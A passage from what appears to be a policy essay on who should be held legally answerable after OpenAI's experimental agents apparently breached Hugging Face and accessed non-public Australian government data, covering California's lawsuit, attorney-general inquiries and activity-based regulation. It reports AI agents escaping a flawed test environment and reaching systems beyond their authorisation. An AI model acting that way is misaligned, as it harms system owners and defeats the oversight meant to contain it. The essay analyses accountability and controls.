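California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, each would owe $1.75 million for that attack alone. Either sum is small for OpenAI. Court orders could matter far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

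A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had not released it, but the wording suggests that officials readily assume AI harm follows a product launch. There was also a US Senate inquiry, which doesn't require legislators to allege that a company broke the law, and an Australian hearing on a separate OpenAI incident. California's complaint says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

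The European Commission was the exception in relying on a law written for AI models, when it sent developers its formal questions in August.

### The right unit, or the easiest to summon?

The authorities pursued companies because a court can't summon a model and the 700 agents had no legal existence apart from OpenAI. A law triggered by the research model's training compute would also have made OpenAI answerable, so the choice of defendant is weak evidence of which trigger is best.

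California's allegations are better evidence because they concern how OpenAI ran the company. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored warnings and misled the public. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta has an interest in winning the case, and OpenAI may refute parts of it. But OpenAI's own dates show that it carried on after two alerts, which examining the research model would not have revealed. A duty that covered the whole firm would have applied to those decisions.

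A duty on whoever operates a dangerous test would also have made OpenAI answerable, because it was both developer and operator. In Irregular's tests the two roles were separate, and the official response to those tests looks more like a matter of convenience. The subpoenas reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and California named two OpenAI entities as defendants. None of these actions named Google, Meta or Irregular, whose set-up connected the breaches at four developers. But the authorities may have started with the most serious incident, and the FTC's later demands could still reach the others.

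OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. If that complaint is valid, it supports activity-based regulation. A rule could require anyone who gives an agent hacking tasks with reduced safeguards to isolate it, monitor it and stop it if it escapes, regardless of who trained the model. This rule would have applied to Irregular in May and to OpenAI in July. It would not have covered OpenAI's earlier decision to train a model for persistence and teamwork, a decision that test contractors do not make.
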